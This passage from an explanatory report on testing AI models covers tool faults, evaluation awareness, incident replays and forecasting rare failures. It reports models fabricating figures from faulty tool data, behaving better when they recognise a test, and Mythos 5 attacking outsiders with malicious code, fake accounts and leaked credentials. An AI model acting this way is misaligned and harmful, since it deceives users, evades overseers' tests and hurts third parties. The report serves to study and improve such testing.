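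That small average combines large gains and large losses. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, removing the old replies turned 303 of 595 failures into successes, but also 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Scores rose by 22 points for writing commands to other software and fell by 13 for programming, perhaps because earlier drafts of code are worth keeping. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a check on 40 conversations with one model, removing the replies helped much more than asking again. Old replies therefore make some errors persist, but deleting them all is a poor general remedy. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a different explanation, that models misjudge what the user wants.

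### Agents with faulty tools

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in steps, using tools such as databases and web searches. A false result from one tool can affect every later step. *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 400 tasks and simulated tools. Some faults were visible, such as an error message, while others were hidden, such as a negative stock count in an otherwise normal reply. Temporary faults affected only the first call to the tool, while permanent faults affected every call. The table shows the percentage of tasks that two of the models completed, with and without a warning in their instructions that tools may fail.

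| Fault | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, warned | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0 | 76.3 | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| Visible, temporary | 49.0 | 75.5 | 59.8 | 65.3 |
| Visible, permanent | 27.0 | 39.5 | 30.0 | 42.5 |
| Hidden, temporary | 5.8 | 27.8 | 6.8 | 43.3 |
| Hidden, permanent | 6.0 | 25.3 | 9.0 | 34.0 |

Without the warning, hidden faults that lasted for one call did about as much damage as permanent ones. In the one-call case, a second call would have returned the right value, but an agent that trusts the first result has no reason to make one. Zhu and colleagues also count unnecessary tool calls, which serve as a measure of agents' recovery time.

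Agents recover much better when correct information reaches them without their having to check deliberately. In *Don't Blindly Trust It*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answer questions by searching an encyclopedia. It scored 44.8 with correct pages and 4.7 when every search returned the wrong text. When only early results were misleading and later searches could return correct pages, it scored 39.1. With no evidence at all, it scored 22.3. The no-evidence run is a useful addition to the undisturbed run because it shows that lasting false evidence was worse than none.

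A model can be misled even when it has found the true evidence. In *DRNOISE* (2026), a single misleading document cut GPT-5.4's accuracy on research questions from 81.7% to 15.7%, although its searches had also found the true evidence in all 100 tasks checked. The model also searched less, 4.5 times per task instead of 7.1.

To show that an agent ignored a correction, a tester has to record when the correction arrived. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults into 1,191 runs of retail and airline tasks. In one type of fault, the booking tool reported a successful change but left the reservation as it was. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and also saw evidence against it. That evidence came before the agent first used the affected fact in only 17 of these runs. In the other 27 it came afterwards, so the agent's initial mistake does not show that it disregarded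 a correction.

How an agent fails also matters, since a user can act on "the data is unavailable" but may not notice a wrong figure. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four models on 30 tasks with nine types of fault, in 2,100 faulted runs. The models still reached the right answer in 19% to 68% of runs, but in 6% to 26% they gave a wrong or unsupported answer as fact. In one run, a tool returned only half of the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of the correct $48,750.

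Incomplete data led to such false answers in 38% of runs, compared with 15% when the system denied access to a file. The 38% may be an underestimate, because in some runs the fault never occurred or changed nothing. If all the false answers came from the 223 runs in which the fault changed the data, the rate for those runs would be 56%.

Telling the agents never to invent values reduced the overall rate of false answers from 17.3% to 13.7%, but didn't reduce the rate for incomplete data. Using a second, stronger model to monitor the agent, with programs to check its figures, reduced the rate to 10.8% overall but only to 32% for incomplete data. An answer calculated from half the rows is consistent with everything the tool returned, so checking it against the tool's output can't reveal the error.

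### Whether the faults resembled real ones

Kaynar and colleagues used real files and databases, and three of their nine faults came from the operating system or a local web server. The others imitated errors that real components produce. But how often each type of fault appeared in the experiment depended on how many tasks it could be applied to, not on how often it occurs in real use. A locked database led to false answers in 6.1% of runs. If nine faults in ten were locked databases and the rest were incomplete data, about 9% of faults would lead to a false answer. If the proportions were reversed, 35% would.

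Other experiments used less natural faults. The wrong text in the encyclopedia test was often obviously irrelevant, so Zhang's team also tried plausible but incorrect pages. The score was 9.5, well below the 22.3 scored with no evidence. The misleading document in *DRNOISE* is closer to an attack than an accident. There is some evidence that similar failures occur without an injected fault. *AlphaEval* (2026), an evaluation of agents on production tasks, describes models that found nothing current in their searches and gave outdated information from their training without saying so.

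Laban and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations don't represent real ones. Splitting every instruction as finely as possible is a harsh test, although in a smaller experiment two pieces were enough to cause the problem. They think their results probably understate the problem, because real users may change their minds or never supply all the details. But a real user might also notice a wrong assumption and correct it. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real follow-up questions from patients, GPT-5's score similarly fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, though follow-up questions may simply be harder.

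These experiments don't give an operational failure rate, because they measure what happens after a disruption, not how often disruptions occur. GPT-4o's average score on the four tasks, for example, would be about 85 if a fifth of its users supplied their instructions in pieces and 75 if half did.

A developer can get the frequencies of visible tool faults from error logs. Agents recover worst from hidden faults, which leave no error message and so don't appear in those logs. To estimate how common hidden faults are, the developer would have to check a random sample of apparently successful tool results against the original data.

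## Making stress tests of language models realistic

A language model may detect from a prompt that it is being tested and then behave differently than it would with a real user, whereas an image classifier processes a staged photograph of a sign like any other photograph. A stress test of a language model that doesn't look like real use can therefore give the wrong failure rate, even for the situation it depicts. Reweighting can't correct this error because weights only adjust for how often a situation comes up.

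Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that it has already influenced the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as intended and respects the limits it has been given. If the model recognises a share a of the test runs, then

failure rate in the test = a × (failure rate when aware) + (1 − a) × (failure rate when unaware)

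Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10% of runs when it doesn't recognise that it is being tested and in 1% when it does. If it recognises 20% of the tests, it breaks the rule in 8.2% of test runs. If the next version behaves the same way but recognises 90% of the tests, the figure falls to 1.9%, an apparent improvement of more than fourfold. With users it never mistakes for testers, the model would still break the rule 10% of the time.

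### How testers measure recognition

Testers can show a finished conversation to a separate copy of the model and ask whether it came from a test. They can also search the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for remarks about being tested. More broadly, they can search for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody will check or score the answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied all three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. In the table, scheming means covertly working against the user's or developer's wishes, and reward hacking means scoring well through an unintended shortcut.

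| Source of the conversation | Detector calls it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Real conversation, new final answer | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.08% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

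The detector relied mostly on obvious cues such as exam-style questions. If it sorted equal numbers of scheming tests and real conversations, it would be right about 97% of the time. The total variation distance between the two sources is therefore at least about 95%, by the rule for classifiers described earlier.

But a test that is easy to recognise isn't always misleading. GPT-5.2 rarely reasoned about scoring when it solved AIME problems, and it has little reason to do mathematics differently for a tester. Recognition matters most when a model could choose to behave better for a tester than for a user.

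Anthropic uses another measure, in which an investigator examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools and a judge scores each test conversation from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test seems to have shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of conversations scored 6 or more in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the developer's published report on its tests), compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5, all earlier models. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behaviour. Without the size and direction of the effect, a reader can't use the 43% to correct a failure rate.

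Models can also come to recognise tests more often during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported that the rate of recognition rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late version of one experimental OpenAI model. Some of the alignment training that his organisation, Apollo Research, carried out with OpenAI at least doubled the rate in another model. Training meant to improve a model's behaviour can therefore also make that behaviour harder to measure.

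### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can measure how awareness of being tested affects a model's behaviour by keeping the task the same and changing only what the model is told about it. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a honeypot, a task that tempts a model to cheat, and added one line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, falling from 57% to 53%.

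The post calls these results very tentative. They come from a few days' work, and the comparison uses a single honeypot. They may also understate the effect, since the model could have suspected a test even without the added line.

On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5. Yet it cheated on an ordinary programming task whose scoring had exploitable flaws. peralice judged that Fable 5.2 lied and exploited weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5. If peralice is right, the honeypots made Fable 5.2, the newer model, look much more honest than it was.

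Hobbhahn describes an experiment in which removing a model's awareness of being tested made covert harmful behaviour more common, and adding awareness made it less common. METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced models, concludes from its work on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that it might become more worried about future models if they misbehave much less in tests, because they may have learned to avoid detection. It says that ordinary testing before release can't settle whether they have without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

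### The UK AI Security Institute's replay

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models and deliberately gave them internet access. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 runs. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

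Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas". Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested whether it would have stopped if it had known they were real. On long tasks, software periodically replaces a model's earlier work with a summary. The investigators took the summary from just before the malicious submission and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. The model then continued for up to 50 turns, while another program invented the responses to its actions. They also asked it separately about the situation.

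With about four additions, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also included a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. (Preparing an attack counted as continuing.) Asking a model about harm is therefore a poor substitute for testing what it does. The wording of the question also matters. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked where they said an attack would harm somebody, but for three of them the mismatch between their answers and their actions almost disappeared when the investigators asked only whether the maintainer was real.

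A model may suspect that a scenario is fake even when it includes realistic details. Models often took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was bait, although many human developers include such a file in their projects. In some answers, models treated the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation.

In a second experiment, the investigators ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises and recorded how often they tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%, Opus 5 in 1% and Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 never did.

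Anthropic's newer models attacked far less than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, though it identified the test's purpose 45% of the time when asked afterwards. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from the models recognizing the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about the explanation.

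A model's suspicions about a test can bias the result in either direction. The test may overstate the risk if the model thinks its targets are simulated and attacks more freely because nobody would get hurt, or understate it if the model thinks somebody is checking its conduct and holds back. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote that its tool results were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's higher attack rate might partly reflect a correct belief that nothing was real.

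A low attack rate can also result from practical obstacles rather than restraint. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 didn't complete an attack, the main explanation in their reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as trouble creating an account. In 153 of 200 runs, Opus 4.8 also reached the limit on how much text it could process. A scenario with unrealistically difficult obstacles could make a dangerous model look safe.

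### Anthropic's incidents

Anthropic had the opposite problem. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which a testing partner's prompts told Claude models that they had no internet access, although a configuration error had connected them to it. In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used credentials that one of them leaked to enter a company's database.

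The environment was real, but the model mostly described it as simulated. Anthropic showed each tool result from the incident, without the preceding context, to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged 79% of the results to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had reached that conclusion in only about 1% of its steps.

Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. When the model saw stronger signs of a real internet just before it committed to the upload, the share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted against outside systems about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only an explicit statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped the original upload plan in every run, and in 22% of runs the model then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

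This seems to conflict with AISI's replay, in which none of the 16 clarifications stopped the model. Where the information appeared may explain part of the difference. When Anthropic reminded the model, immediately before its next action, which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time, but with three of its own turns in between, it stopped only 40% of the time. AISI put its clarifications in a summary, and the model then worked for many turns. Testers who vary the realism of a scenario should therefore also vary when the model learns the facts.

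Anthropic also built a simulated version of the incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. In AISI's exercises, those two newer models tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of runs. The scenarios and the definitions of failure differed, but a gap this large suggests that neither figure is a good estimate of how often these models would act this way in real use.

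In Anthropic's simulation, the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The result does not show whether they would have stopped on the real internet or convinced themselves that it was simulated too. Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when the model writes that it is in a simulation. They note that OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic, so models sometimes act on this belief while doing real work.

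Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. It has since added one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 also raised its assessment of catastrophic alignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

### Tests built from real conversations

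One way to avoid artificial prompts is to use real ones. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI call their method deployment simulation:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message.
2. Let the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, and count the known kinds.
4. After release, repeat the count on real traffic and compare.

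The analysis covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. GPT-5.2 appeared to recognise these tests as tests only slightly more often than it appeared to mistake real use for a test (second row of the earlier table).

Deployment simulation uses a representative sample, so it can be compared directly with a stress set. OpenAI's stress set, "Challenging Prompts", contains real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, the rate of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half after a release. Challenging Prompts predicted the direction of change in 7 of them, about as well as chance, and deployment simulation did so in 12. The sample is small, but the result suggests that a model can improve on old failures without improving in ordinary use.

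The forecasts of actual rates were less impressive. They correlated strongly with the later rates across 60 comparisons (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but this may largely reflect stable differences between common and rare kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, assuming that rates would stay the same as in the previous model did about as well overall.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test software and the live system. With those removed, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A realistic test therefore needs tools that behave as they do in the live system, as well as real prompts.

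OpenAI also uses this kind of simulation in its system cards. In a simulation using more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. But in AISI's stress scenarios, Astra attacked outsiders more than four times as often as Sol. Both results can be correct, because ordinary coding rarely resembles an attack exercise with no easy solution.

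### Scoring realism

An agent's tools make simulation harder because they can change files, send messages or depend on a website as it was last month. Letting an unreleased model use live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They measured how convincing these were by asking a judge to pick the real continuation of a task over a simulated one.

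With a basic simulator, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original conversation, a copy of the code from the right date, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge were guessing.

A tester could score any set of scenarios this way and rewrite the ones that the judge identifies easily. But a score near 50% only shows that this judge, based on GPT-5.4, couldn't tell the difference. A more capable model might, so testers need to repeat the check with each new generation of models. As with images, they also shouldn't discard a scenario just because it looks unusual.

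### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A sample of real conversations, like any representative sample, will miss most very rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from prompts on which the model has not visibly failed.

A prompt that has produced only safe answers may still have a small chance, p, of producing a harmful one. Testers can estimate p with the prompt repetition tests described earlier, or sometimes calculate the probability of a particular harmful answer directly. Most of the risk usually comes from the few prompts with the highest p, so the researchers forecast how the highest p will rise as the number of prompts grows.

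They first convert each p into a score:

score = −log(−log p)

The statistics of extreme values suggests that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line. Let score(n) be the level that one prompt in n exceeds. Then

log(1/n) = a × score(n) + b, so score(n) = −(log n + b) ÷ a

The tester finds a (a negative number) and b by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test, then puts in a larger n. (The published version of the last formula has the wrong sign before b.) Converting the score back gives the forecast:

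p(n) = exp(−exp(−score(n)))

In practice, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm of p by the same fraction. For an example with two points instead of ten, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the tenth-highest p is 1 in a million and the highest is 1 in 10,000. Their base-10 logarithms are −6 and −4, so the fraction is two thirds.

| Number of prompts | Expected highest p | Source |
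|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Test |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Test |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 | Forecast |

A conventional test with one answer per prompt would almost certainly have found no failures and no sign of a prompt that fails one time in 60. But the forecast is sensitive to the few highest values of p. If the highest p in the test had been 1 in 30,000, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would have been about 1 in 310.

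Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. It was off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 powers of ten), compared with 250 for a simpler method. If the 72% and the average error describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Those misses involved very small probabilities, and the average error in the probability was below two percentage points.

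The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller experiment in which the researchers sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, where they were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. For tests of misaligned choices, such as seeking power, the average error was a factor of about 1.15. Those tests used multiple-choice questions, and the researchers caution that a model's answers to them may not match its behaviour elsewhere.

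Many small risks can also add up. If 50,000 prompts each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is over 99%. The same method can forecast this combined risk from 1,000 test prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

All these forecasts assume that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts. In the misuse experiments, another language model wrote both. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports reliable forecasts for "unseen" queries, but its 7,725 queries were 25 paraphrases each of 309 originals. If the researchers split the paraphrases at random, as their description suggests, almost every original had paraphrases in both the test set and the "unseen" set. The result would then be better evidence about new wordings than about new kinds of request.

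### What past conversations leave out

Privacy rules limit which conversations a developer can use. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from users who allowed it, and automatically removed identifying details. They excluded temporary chats, business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, and technical limits ruled out conversations with attached files. Their estimates apply best to the traffic that remained. Suppose misbehaviour occurs 10 times per 100,000 answers in the included traffic and 40 times per 100,000 in the excluded traffic, which makes up 30% of use. The overall rate would then be 19 per 100,000, almost twice the estimate.

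Outside testers usually can't see private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried a public substitute, WildChat. It contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who got free access to ChatGPT in return for agreeing to publication. Forecasts from WildChat for three GPT-5 models were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from private data. That is surprisingly good, given that the conversations were old and people knew they would become public.

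Predictions based on WildChat had errors about 37 times as large for six categories of failures linked to agents as for the other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, so the sample contained few of the long tasks with tools on which Mythos 5 went wrong.

Newer conversations would narrow this gap, but no archive contains requests that people have not yet had a reason to make. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will bring it new tasks and attackers will try new kinds of misuse. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do. Jones and colleagues also leave out attackers who adapt their prompts to the model's answers.

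Testers could start from a real conversation and change one thing, such as giving the model a new tool or making the permitted solution impossible. Most of the context would stay natural, but testers would no longer know how often such a conversation occurs in real use, so it would belong in the stress set. UK AISI says a key next step is to search for failures while keeping tests realistic.

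## Deciding when the two results disagree, and when to retest

A model can do well on a representative sample and badly on a stress set, or the reverse. If the first result reliably predicted the second, testers could skip the stress set. Researchers have looked for such a link by testing many models on both familiar data (from the training distribution) and shifted data (from a different one).

### Does familiar accuracy predict shifted accuracy?

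The best evidence for a link comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, by Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021). They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted images against its accuracy on familiar ones. For many pairs of datasets, the points fell almost exactly on a line. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that the line accounts for.

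| Familiar images | Shifted images | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt version of CIFAR-10 | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | The same images with artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| Satellite photographs, 2002 to 2013 | Satellite photographs, 2016 to 2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras, pretrained models | Cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras, models trained from scratch | Cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

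The line is straight only on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the step from 84.1% to 97.7% is as large as the step from 97.7% to 99.87%. In the cases checked, training a model for longer or on more data moved it along the same line.

Even an R² of 0.99 would help the carmaker less than it seems to. The line predicts how far accuracy will drop in fog, but someone must first test many other models in fog to fit it. The fit also looks good partly because the models range from very poor to excellent. The line may not help the carmaker choose between two good models whose scores in familiar conditions differ by a fraction of a point.

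Some shifts did not follow this pattern. In Camelyon17, models look for tumours in tissue images, and the shifted images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models that were about 95% accurate on images from the training hospitals scored between 50% (no better than guessing) and 95% on images from the new one.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, examined Camelyon17 more closely. They took ten trained networks and retrained the last layer of each from ten random starting points, for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 classifiers. Within most of the ten groups, classifiers with higher familiar accuracy had lower shifted accuracy. The differences in familiar accuracy were small, and in some groups the pattern was visible only in enlarged plots. The pattern was much clearer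 in a second batch of classifiers trained to rely on different features of the images. Teney and colleagues also found it, to varying extents, on four of five other datasets, using standard training methods.

They attribute this to models learning shortcuts, which are patterns that help on familiar data and mislead elsewhere. For example, metal crash barriers might appear mostly beside signs with high speed limits in the carmaker's training photographs. A model that uses the barriers as a clue would then read blurred signs better at home, but worse in a country that puts barriers along village streets.

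Earlier researchers could easily have missed this reversal. It disappeared when Teney and colleagues kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together. Developers who keep only the models with the best scores on familiar data can miss a trade-off in the same way, because they discard the models that would reveal it. Teney and colleagues admit that it is hard to estimate how common reversals are, and they recommend tracking several measures instead of one.

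### What studies from 2025 and 2026 add

Recent work suggests that the link between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data depends on how different the shifted data are. *Self-supervised Benchmark Lottery on ImageNet* (2025) found that *ImageNet* accuracy correlated at 0.99 with accuracy on two close variants of the same test set, but at about 0.6 (an R² of 0.36) with accuracy on artistic renditions, sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025), which changes images in gradual steps, also found that familiar and shifted accuracy rise together. Larger models performed better under these changes, but their higher familiar accuracy explained the advantage.

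Two studies led by Olawale Salaudeen challenge the link. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that many popular shifted test sets don't contain the shifts that would make shortcuts fail. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* gives the example of a model that has seen cows mostly on grass and camels mostly on sand. New photographs of cows on grass would differ in some ways from those the model has seen, but they wouldn't reveal whether it identifies the animal by the background.

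In the other study, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) find that the positive correlation often comes from averaging over very different kinds of input. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* reports that some of the best models for reading chest X-rays at one hospital had a high average at a second hospital but were the worst models on up to 75% of patients there.

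A model can have the better average accuracy and still be less accurate for a group that includes most of the patients. Suppose model A is right for 88% of the patients in a group that makes up three quarters of the total, and for 95% of the rest, while model B is right for 90% and 80%. Model A is worse for the larger group, but its average is 89.8% against 87.5% for model B. The researchers' figure of 75% is an extreme case, because they used a program that searches for groups of inputs on which the usual pattern does not hold. But the groups it found had recognisable content in common, so they are probably not chance collections of hard images.

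In a provenance shift, the link between the source of the data and the right answer changes. For example, a clinic that supplied most of the positive cases in training might supply few of them in use. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) measured accuracy under such shifts on the group of inputs that each model handled worst. Across five runs, worst-group accuracy on familiar data did not strongly predict worst-group accuracy on shifted data, but the size of the shift did.

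Good results on one stress set may not carry over to another either. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) points out that better language models tend to do better on every test, so two stress scores will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. It therefore removes the effect of the familiar score first. Suppose that scores in fog and in snow correlate at 0.85 across many models, and that each correlates at 0.9 with the familiar score. The remaining correlation is

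(0.85 − 0.9 × 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.9²) = 0.21

A model that does better in fog than you'd expect from its score in familiar conditions would then be only slightly more likely than other models to do the same in snow.

Accuracy on familiar inputs can also fail to predict how well a model detects unfamiliar ones, which it must do to hand over to the driver. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found that, across 56 image models, detection first improved as accuracy on familiar inputs rose, then got worse as accuracy rose further.

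The evidence is thinner for language models. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025), LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct solved every instance of an artificial task at the familiar reasoning depth of two, and almost none at other depths. These models are small by current standards and the task was deliberately narrow, so the result is weak evidence about how the best models reason. It does show that a model can score perfectly on familiar cases and fail almost completely on nearby ones. The ranking of two frontier models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, also differed between ordinary coding and attack exercises.

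A good score under familiar conditions is a reason for mild optimism about similar conditions, but it does not replace a stress test, especially if the model might be relying on a shortcut that would fail under new conditions.

### Accuracy and adversarial robustness

Some researchers have argued that accuracy and robustness to attacks must conflict. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved this for an invented task. Each input belongs to one of two classes. It has one strong clue to its class, which is right 95% of the time, and many weak clues, which together are right more than 99% of the time. An attacker can change every clue by a small amount, enough to reverse the weak clues but not the strong one.

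Now take a classifier that is right on 99% of ordinary inputs:

1. In 5% of ordinary inputs, the strong clue is wrong. The classifier makes mistakes on only 1% of all inputs, so it must get at least four fifths of this 5% right, by following the weak clues.
2. The attacker takes an input whose strong clue is right and reverses its weak clues. The result looks just like an ordinary input from the other class whose strong clue is wrong.
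3. The classifier therefore follows the weak clues at least 80% of the time and gives the wrong answer.
4. At best, it is right on 20% of the 95% of inputs whose strong clue is right, or 19% of all attacked inputs.

A classifier that used only the strong clue would score 95% with or without the attack. No amount of training data would remove this trade-off, because it comes from the task.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image collections aren't like this. In the four they measured, after they excluded a handful of duplicates and very noisy images, the distance between the closest images with different labels was at least three times the usual size of an attack. An attack of the usual size therefore can't make an image of one class look like an image of another. They proved that for such data, a classifier that assigns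 each image to the class with the nearest member is both perfectly accurate and robust. They blamed the observed trade-off on training methods, and found that dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, reduced it for some of those methods.

Both proofs can be right, because the classes overlap in the invented task and are well separated in the image collections. But building Yang and colleagues' classifier requires every possible image of each class, so their proof is little help in training one. It also covers only tiny changes to pixels, not much larger ones such as heavy fog.

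The practical problem remains in later work. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also attributes it to the difficulty of learning robust classifiers that generalize well. *One Model, Many Behaviors* found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on familiar data. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) reports that methods which discourage shortcuts often do the same, and expresses the hope that models will learn to rely on the causes of the right answer. But Tsipras and colleagues themselves found that adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when training images were scarce, most clearly for handwritten digits. A developer who makes a model more robust should still expect to lose some ordinary accuracy, and has to measure how much.

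### Choosing between two road-sign models

Suppose the carmaker retrains its road-sign reader, model A, on foggy photographs and gets model B. Model B reads signs much better in fog but slightly worse in clear weather.

| Condition | Share of inputs in use | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather | 90% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Night rain | 9% | 5% | 5% |
| Fog | 1% | 40% | 10% |
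| Operational failure rate | | 1.75% | 1.90% |

Model A has the lower operational failure rate, but only just. If fog replaces clear weather and makes up a share f of driving, the two rates are

model A: 1.36% + 39% × f

model B: 1.815% + 8.5% × f

A and B have equal failure rates when f, the share of driving done in fog, is about 1.5%. Few carmakers could be sure that this share is 1% rather than 2%. On the foggy coast, where it is 10%, A fails on 5.3% of signs and B on 2.7%.

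The choice depends just as much on severity. B does less harm overall if a misread sign in fog is more than 1.5 times as harmful as one elsewhere. If it is twice as harmful, A's weighted total is 2.15 and B's is 2.00. With the factor of twenty used earlier, the totals are 9.35 for A and 3.80 for B.

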